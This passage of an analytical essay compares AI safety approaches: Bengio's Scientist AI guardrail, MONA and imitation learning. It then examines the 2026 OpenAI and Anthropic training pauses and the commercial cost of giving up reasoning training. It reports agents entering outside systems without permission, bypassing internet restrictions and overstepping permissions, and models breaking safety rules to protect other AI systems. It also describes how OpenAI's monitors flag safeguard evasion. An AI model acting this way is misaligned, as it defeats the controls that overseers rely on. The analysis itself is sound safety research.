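A laboratory then measures a battery life of 31 hours. If that result had a 5% chance of appearing when the battery really lasts two days and a 60% chance when it doesn't, the probability of a two-day battery falls to about 8%. An imitator trained on a thousand enthusiastic reviews would tend to write another. Scientist AI should instead conclude that the reviewers are wrong and look for a reason, such as that they were paid.

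A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that help settle a question, somewhat like a reasoning model's chain of thought. For a mathematical conjecture, these might be the steps of a proof. The main network, the Predictor, assigns a probability to each step, and the system combines these probabilities.

The design also forbids developers to reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Suppose a model forecasts that a bank will fail, customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If developers kept whichever version forecast most accurately after release, they would favour versions that make their own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues let developers select versions only by how well they explain a fixed set of data. News of the bank's failure can enter the data for a later training run, but only as an ordinary observation.

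Most of this is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling must achieve but give no finished method. They also assume that a model trained mostly on records of what people said will learn to assign sensible probabilities to plain facts in fields such as politics or management, where direct measurements are rare. They say this premise needs testing.

### The guardrail and its guarantee

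The first planned use is as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Predictor estimates the chance that the action will cause some specified harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the risk is too high. The 2026 paper works out the rule for the Predictor's own answers. It compares the odds of a harm H if the answer goes out with the odds if the system stays silent:

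increase = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

The program withholds the answer if the increase in the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), reaches a chosen limit α, where p is the chance of harm. An answer that would raise p from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and one that would raise it from 1% to 3% increases them by 1.12. With α = 1, the program would release the first answer and withhold the second.

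A guardrail is only useful if the Predictor doesn't have goals of its own that lead it to underrate certain harms. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor, and express this as a limit on the probability:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

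They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually need many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge about 100 messages per user. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to stay small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for the harm it later causes.

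The inequality is simple algebra, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either one in practice. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is also a poor guide, because a network's errors usually share causes. A Predictor that underrates every slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors because of one mistaken belief. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but it is the example that makes the danger look so remote. They propose searching for dangerous Predictors, which could prove that R is too large but not that it is small.

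The guarantee is also limited to the risk that a Predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or people who deliberately use the system for harm. It also doesn't show whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes a similarly limited claim, that such a system won't lie but may withhold knowledge.

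### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Companies mostly want agents, but the original Scientist AI was not one. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio described a way to extend it to agents. A developer can ask an honest Predictor how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and use the answers to help choose an action. Bengio said he could train such an agent in a modified way that provides the same kind of guarantee.

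Hubinger and colleagues' warning about agents built from predictors applies here too, because the agent may choose plans that only look good to observers. Bengio would ask the Predictor whether the goal has actually been achieved, instead of what a camera or a customer would report. If the Predictor can separate these questions, his agent avoids that problem.

An agent needs a more accurate Predictor than a guardrail does. An agent that compares a thousand possible actions and takes the one with the best forecast will tend to choose actions whose risks the Predictor has underrated, because their forecasts are too favorable. Bengio sees an advantage in using one model as both agent and guardrail, because the agent then has no separate guardrail to fool, but the two would also make the same errors.

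The published proof doesn't yet cover such agents. When the paper appeared in July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described them as a current research direction. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, and independent checks and operating controls would add protection.

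### Whether Scientist AI could keep up

Bengio claims that a developer could switch to Scientist AI without losing capability. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said it can use the same kinds of network, the same training algorithm and mostly the same data as current models. The main changes are to the training objective and the data format. He also thinks it might reason better than current models, because a model that has learned what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

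LawZero goes further and says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This claim is about one system and doesn't compare it with its rivals. A system can be honest without being very useful, like a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competitive performance depends on separate assumptions, and their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation keep increasing.

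The Explainer may be the best reason to expect that Scientist AI could match the gains of reasoning models. Training could favour chains of reasoning that make a known proof or program result more probable, so the system would learn how to reason from checked answers instead of human examples. The design would permit this because the answers are fixed facts that the system can't influence. But nobody has shown that this training works as well as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and long agent tasks have few such answers.

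LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and training data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning is faster but loses the mathematical guarantee. The papers on LawZero's research page include no direct comparison of capability, so Bengio's claim remains a prediction.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, doubted it for another reason. If honesty made models more capable, he said, companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that people in the companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that competition is so fierce that companies put all their attention into small improvements to the current method. Trying another would take people, new code and money. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma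 haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories prefer agents because they expect immediate profits and lower costs from them.

Wiblin suggested that a leading company would not move a fifth of its staff to an untested method, because it would fall behind if the method failed, but that a company already losing might take the risk. Bengio called this plausible but named no company. He was more interested in a coalition of countries, and thought middle powers such as Canada and Britain might overtake the leading laboratories by specialising in safety.

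LawZero doesn't have enough money to settle the question itself. It had raised about $35 million by the spring of 2026 and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support, but a full-scale model would cost billions. Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail doesn't remove the problem. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, so LawZero would have to match the leading companies' models before it could reliably supervise them.

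Critics therefore say that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models improve so quickly and cost so much to match. Bengio conceded in the interview that he couldn't guarantee it would come in time. He thought it was still worth trying because he finds even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable and sees no better path. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't give a company a reason to make its next model depend on the research succeeding. Bengio also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Slower development would give LawZero more time.

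### One job under each approach

Suppose the best plan for a factory's parts buyer is to drop a reliable supplier today, for a reason no buyer has thought of, and the benefit will take three years to appear. If the human-level bound holds, an imitator won't propose the plan. A MONA agent could learn it only if the overseer, perhaps after reading the agent's explanation, could see in advance why it would help. Scientist AI could rate the plan highly as long as another part of the system suggested it. An ordinary reinforcement learner might find the plan by trial and error, but only if it had a realistic simulation to practise in.

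Now suppose the harmful plan is to gradually shift orders to a company the buyer secretly controls. A perfect imitator of honest buyers would never do this, but an imitator trained on all buyers occasionally would, because some real buyers do. MONA wouldn't reward the early steps for the later theft, but it removes only the incentive, and the model may have learned about such fraud in pretraining. Scientist AI should recognise the fraud and block it if its estimates are honest and somebody has defined the harm to look for.

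Cohen has worked on both imitation and Scientist AI. With Hutter he argued that imitation is probably safe, but in the 2026 paper he and his co-authors blame it for passing on human drives such as self-preservation. *AI Safety* gives a recent example, in which models broke safety rules to protect other AI systems. These positions are consistent if the danger comes from combining human drives with superhuman ability, as Bengio and colleagues put it. An imitator near human level might want to avoid being switched off but be unable to prevent it. Cohen and Bengio have also argued together that penalising a reinforcement learner for drifting from an imitator gives weak protection, so neither can easily recommend that compromise.

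A developer choosing a method now could start using imitation or MONA with existing tools, but not Scientist AI. Imitation gives up the gains from rewarding correct answers as well as those from long agent tasks. MONA gives up mainly the long-task gains but also lacks the human-level bound, so it is more attractive to developers who mostly fear long hidden plans. We don't know how much performance MONA would lose on real long tasks, because Farquhar and colleagues left tests in realistic settings to later work.

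## The pauses in reinforcement learning in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed parts of their training several times in 2026 for safety reasons. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission during tests or training. The scope and length of the pauses are the best evidence of how much capability leading developers will give up.

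### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

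A developer following the new rule pauses to make a model safer only when its lead over competitors is long enough. Suppose making a model safe enough would take three months. A company with a one-year lead could stop and still be ahead when it restarted, but a company with a one-month lead would carry on. Amodei has written that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new rule probably requires few pauses.

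Anthropic nevertheless held back a model in the months after the change. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company, cites a message in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result. But the company delayed the release, not the training, so it could presumably keep using Mythos for its own work.

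### The August pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The reasons were an incident in July and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI planned to release soon, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and was using smaller runs to study how the models behaved and to test its safeguards.

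OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had resumed part of the paused work. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra less than a week later.

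Research lost more than those two weeks. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored restricted code execution, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't quantify either.

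In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model.

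The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the compute used for the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than updating it). If a training run uses 10,000 chips to generate attempts at problems and 5,000 to update the model, monitoring the attempts would take about 2,000 more chips, a 13% increase in the total. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, suggested that the added expense could force OpenAI to raise its prices in the long term.

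OpenAI is also improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks, training models to be more honest about what they have done, and trying to reduce behaviour that exploits flaws in rewards. These measures make outcome-based training safer without replacing it. They are less drastic than MONA, which would stop rewarding an action for its later consequences.

Anthropic described its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which a model practises and earns rewards), but not its lower-risk ones. Anthropic chose what to pause by the risk of the environment, while OpenAI's two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy.

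Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies, and thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### OpenAI's September pause and a shelved model

OpenAI's next pause was broader. After another incident on 20 September, the company stopped training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company also stopped evaluating these models and running them with tools. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and inference on frontier models on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven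 days.

In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic, at least, gained ground during the pause by releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But the pause lasted eleven days, which is short compared with the months between major models.

On 28 September, before restarting training, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make such arguments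 as rigorous for AI. Even so, under the proposal companies would have to justify each run instead of continuing by default.

On the same day, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This decision was more expensive because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and gave up sales as well as time.

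Safety and commercial interest probably both favored withholding the model. A business that asks an agent to update one database doesn't want it to change three others, and the developer may be blamed for the damage. The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a capable model that oversteps its instructions. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withhold one that customers found reliable but safety researchers considered dangerous.

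### Training on a copy of the web

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it would train its frontier models without access to the live internet. It had been moving in this direction for months, although Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, presented this as a new safety measure. The September incident happened in a training environment that was already supposed to be offline.

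Agents now practise in what OpenAI calls an offline world, which it built from saved and indexed web pages. There they can still search, browse, use applications, and write and run code. They may communicate with other agents only through approved channels. OpenAI intends to block live internet access until it thinks its safeguards are adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

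OpenAI also used a large amount of computing power to run AI agents that search its training systems for weaknesses. These agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service with a limited connection to the internet. OpenAI has since reserved compute to continue the search and now uses the results when it decides whether training can proceed.

How much capability agents lose this way depends on how closely the copy resembles the real web. OpenAI says models don't need the internet for training or for most testing. An agent can learn to fill in a form or compare two suppliers' prices on saved pages, and the designers can decide exactly what counts as success. But it can't learn from saved pages how a supplier reacts when an order goes wrong, so it may be less prepared for work with real people and changing information.

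OpenAI's restriction removes much of the immediate danger, since a model in training has fewer ways to affect anyone outside, and it keeps the rewards that make reasoning models strong. If it works, OpenAI has less reason to consider training by imitation alone, which would give up those rewards. But the restriction does not address goals that a model may acquire in training and act on after release.

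### Anthropic's delay to its next model

The longest delay to training in 2026 affected pretraining, which a developer training only by imitation would still use. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

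Delaying pretraining also delays everything that comes after it, including reinforcement learning on the new model. But once the new base model is ready, Anthropic can train it with rewards as before.

The company took two other steps that may set it back more than the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. According to Tech Trenches, it also adopted a 14-day waiting period during which staff may use a new frontier model for safety, security and alignment work, but not to develop more capable successors. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argued that these measures make the announcement more than a delay.

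Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are so close to one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Evidence from METR partly supports him. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, losing six weeks of work means losing as much progress as twelve weeks would have produced in 2025.

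Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, considers the delay a step in the right direction but far too small (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't lead China by nearly that long, so he expects a slowdown that long to need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

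### Do pauses hide weak results?

If a training run goes badly, the company has a reason to say it paused the run for safety, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. In August, online commentators quoted by Yicai pointed to recent departures among OpenAI's managers and wondered whether "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for poor runs.

OpenAI's finances made the suspicion somewhat more plausible. Its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue that quarter, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

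These figures could also support the opposite conclusion. A delay hurts a company that is already losing ground more than one with a comfortable lead, so a company in that position would need a strong reason to announce a delay. A failed run is also an unlikely explanation for the August pause, because Astra was released soon afterward. And OpenAI had to admit that it had lost control of its own agents, which was embarrassing, and a company looking for an excuse could have found a more flattering one.

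In September OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity. If a company is short of chips, pausing a training run frees some of them for paying customers. The safety reasons for a pause can still be true, but a shortage makes them easier to act on.

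Anthropic's delay is even harder to check, because nobody outside the company had seen its original schedule. Tech Trenches also shows that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. The S-1 listed the delay among the risk factors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. On 30 November, Amodei presented the same delay as an example of responsible leadership.

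The filing is still the best evidence that Anthropic moved its schedule, because a false statement in such a document can expose a company to legal claims. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule moved for this reason. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up makes it less likely that the company was hiding a technical failure.

New products kept coming out during the pauses. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. If customers notice any delay, it will be in the next model, some time in 2027.

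After the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to $106.45. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so we can't say how much of the rise was related to safety. Still, the price suggests shareholders thought the six-week pause mattered little to Anthropic's future earnings.

Dario Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice.

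The sceptics are right that outsiders can't verify these pauses, and the companies alone decide when their safety work is good enough. There is little direct evidence for their stronger claim, that weak results were the real cause. For an imitation-only developer, the dispute matters less than it seems, because leading companies gave up at most a few weeks of progress for safety, and less if the sceptics are right.

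### Calls to slow down together

Each company that paused risked losing ground to rivals that had not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to, whatever the other does. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but a company that slows alone may lose.

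Proposals to escape this problem came in quick succession:

- In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the call was genuine.
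- In July 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. As Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked for the means to slow down later, and didn't ask anyone to slow down at once.
- In September Altman told his staff that he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, so that work on safety has time to keep up.

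Altman publicly supported the idea. He said a shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also said pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the first joint agreement, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could make future pauses easier to verify, which would answer one of the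 sceptics' complaints, but none of the three commitments requires a company to pause or restricts how it trains its models.

The dilemma does not always stop a company from pausing unilaterally. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed without a promise from the other, but only briefly, and partly to protect themselves from further accidents. Neither accepted a lasting disadvantage while the other carried on.

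### Nobody offered to give up outcome-based training

The plans OpenAI and Anthropic announced call for monitoring reinforcement learning, isolating it from the internet, documenting its risks and delaying it. Neither company proposed to abandon it, although Bengio and others blame it for much of the danger. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

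A rough calculation shows how far the 2026 measures are from the cost of giving up reasoning models. If training compute grows fourfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a method that multiplies the compute a developer needs by F sets it back by about

weeks = 52 × log(F) / log(4)

The ninefold gain from GPT-4o to o1 comes to about 82 weeks. The extra 20% for monitoring, if it applied to all of a company's compute, comes to about 7 weeks.

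| What the developer gives up | Size | Approximate setback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | up to 11 days | under 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's August pause on models for deployment | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | at least 6 weeks | 6 weeks or more |
| OpenAI's monitoring | 20% more compute | at most 7 weeks |
| Reasoning training (no developer has done this) | 9 times the compute | about 82 weeks |

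On these figures, giving up reasoning training would set a developer back as much as nearly fourteen delays like Anthropic's. This comparison is crude, since the figure of 9 is uncertain and comes from the first reasoning models. The pauses also stopped only part of each company's work, so the table probably overstates how far they set the companies back. They were also temporary, while a developer that gave up outcome-based training would fall further behind each year if reasoning models keep improving faster than others.

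Anthropic went four months without releasing Mythos, the longest voluntary delay of the year, but that is only about a fifth of 82 weeks. Anthropic also believed it was ahead when it chose to wait.

The laws that the companies now want would limit models' capability regardless of how they were trained. Amodei asks governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Altman and Brockman propose thresholds too, along with limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. A strict threshold could keep a reasoning model off the market while a weaker imitation-only system was sold. But once a rival showed that its reasoning model was safe enough, it could sell that model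 as well, with all the advantages of outcome-based training.

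## How large a capability gap a developer could accept

By the earlier estimate, giving up reasoning training would set a developer back about 82 weeks, far longer than any pause OpenAI or Anthropic accepted in 2026. Whether a company could accept that delay depends on how many customers would leave and how many accidents and lawsuits it would avoid.

### The gap in months

The 82-week figure (about 19 months) is based on a ninefold compute-equivalent gain and training compute that grows fourfold a year. With the rounder figure of a tenfold gain from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the same calculation gives about 20 months, or about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year.

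The biggest assumption is that the gain stays at 10. That figure comes from models that had received little reinforcement learning, and in 2025 Epoch AI expected companies to increase their spending on it by a few orders of magnitude. If the gain rose to 100, the gap would double to between 34 and 40 months. Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly is a reason to expect the gap to grow more slowly, but not to shrink.

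The conversion also assumes that only compute grows, but pretraining methods improve too. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older finding that the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold each year. If that continues while compute grows four- or fivefold, an imitator's effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, and a tenfold gap corresponds to only 10 or 11 months.

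MIRI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 is much higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold gap would close in 7 to 10 months. In one case, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. But an imitation-only developer probably couldn't match MIRI's pace, because that figure includes gains from training after pretraining. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a reader also objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training.

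Benchmark scores give another estimate that doesn't depend on compute. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, and o3, a reasoning model. They score 137.6 and 147.3 on the ECI, a gap of nearly 10 points. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The gap therefore equals about 15 months of progress at the old pace and 8 months at the new one.

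If a developer without outcome-based training had kept improving at the old pace from April 2025 while its rivals improved at the new one, the gap would have grown by 7 points a year, reaching about 20 points by September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The other developer's model would have scored about 146, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released that model in June 2025, so the developer would have been 15 or 16 months behind.

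This probably overstates how fast the gap grew, since reinforcement learning wasn't the only thing that sped up progress. It may also understate the initial gap, because GPT-4.1 probably learned from human feedback and so was not trained only to imitate humans. The estimates range from about 8 to 20 months, and a developer planning for the future should assume the upper end or more.

### Models that sell while months behind

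Customers already buy models that are behind the best. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed models by an average of three months in October 2025. The average gap was four months in the first months of 2026, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability and about 7 months on a test of reading photographs of furniture being assembled. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The overall lag might therefore be closer to eight months than four. An imitation-only model would be two to five times as far behind.

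Open models' sales are less encouraging than their popularity suggests. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models through one connection. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the share below 30%, although open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

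If open models handle 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they account for about 4% of revenue. Open models are cheaper partly because any company with enough chips can compete to sell access to them. A developer that kept the weights of an imitation-only model private could probably charge more. But customers also choose open models because they can modify them, run them on their own machines and avoid content filters. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about half of open-model use was roleplay. A safety-minded developer may not want to offer those freedoms.

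A small lag can rule out the most valuable work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, despite the excitement about its release. They think more recent open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. But DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, and the newer models probably were too, so their success is weak evidence about whether a model trained only to imitate humans could do the same.

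### What customers pay for

Reasoning models handled almost none of OpenRouter's tokens at the start of 2025 and more than half by late in the year. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that customers prefer them. But the leading companies' new models that year, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, were reasoning models, so customers who wanted the newest model had little choice but to use one. OpenRouter also attracts programmers in particular and handles only about 2% of global AI use, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026).

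Many customers don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues, who also used data from Microsoft's cloud service, found that programmers choose models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or roleplay use much weaker ones. Nine-tenths of all tokens went to models that scored well below the best one available. An imitation-only model could compete for much of that work, at least on quality.

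The work is also becoming more demanding. *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the 2026 journal version of the same study, in which Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis describe how companies use falling prices to buy better models. According to the quoted passage, the median token went to a model with an intelligence score of 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year, so a model that satisfied the typical buyer in January would have been too weak by December.

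How easily customers switch is less clear. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat users, 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more assistants, so people can use a second-best assistant alongside a better one. Businesses rely more heavily on a single model. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those gave over 90% of their work to one. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter use two or more models.

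That loyalty can protect a weaker product. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied usage on OpenRouter after three models came out early that year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users mainly from its predecessor, and demand for it stayed high after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9% against 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark didn't measure, or worked better with particular coding tools. He had only three months of data, and Google limited use of Gemini's free version, so some programmers may have stayed with Claude because they couldn't use Gemini as much as they wanted.

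Companies also keep old models because they have already tested them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that developers continued using Qwen2.5-72B after Alibaba released newer versions, and suggests that they didn't want to repeat their checks and rewrite their prompts. An imitation-only developer could benefit from this once it had customers, but winning them is harder. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the most loyal users were those who adopted a model when it first made some task possible. About 40% of the users who adopted Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro at that point were still using it in the fifth month. A developer more than a year behind would rarely be the first to make a task possible, unless safety was what the customer needed.

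Cutting prices wouldn't make up for this. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts the price of a model by 1%, use of that model through that provider rises by slightly more than 1%. Suppose it rises by 1.1%, and a million tokens cost $3 to produce and sell for $10. Halving the price would multiply sales by about 2.1 and raise revenue by 7%, but profit would fall by 39%, because the developer would earn $2 per million tokens instead of $7.

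Price cuts look even worse in the comparison across different models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, halving the price would increase use by about 4% and cost the developer almost half its revenue. But expensive models tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price, so the first estimate is probably the better guide.

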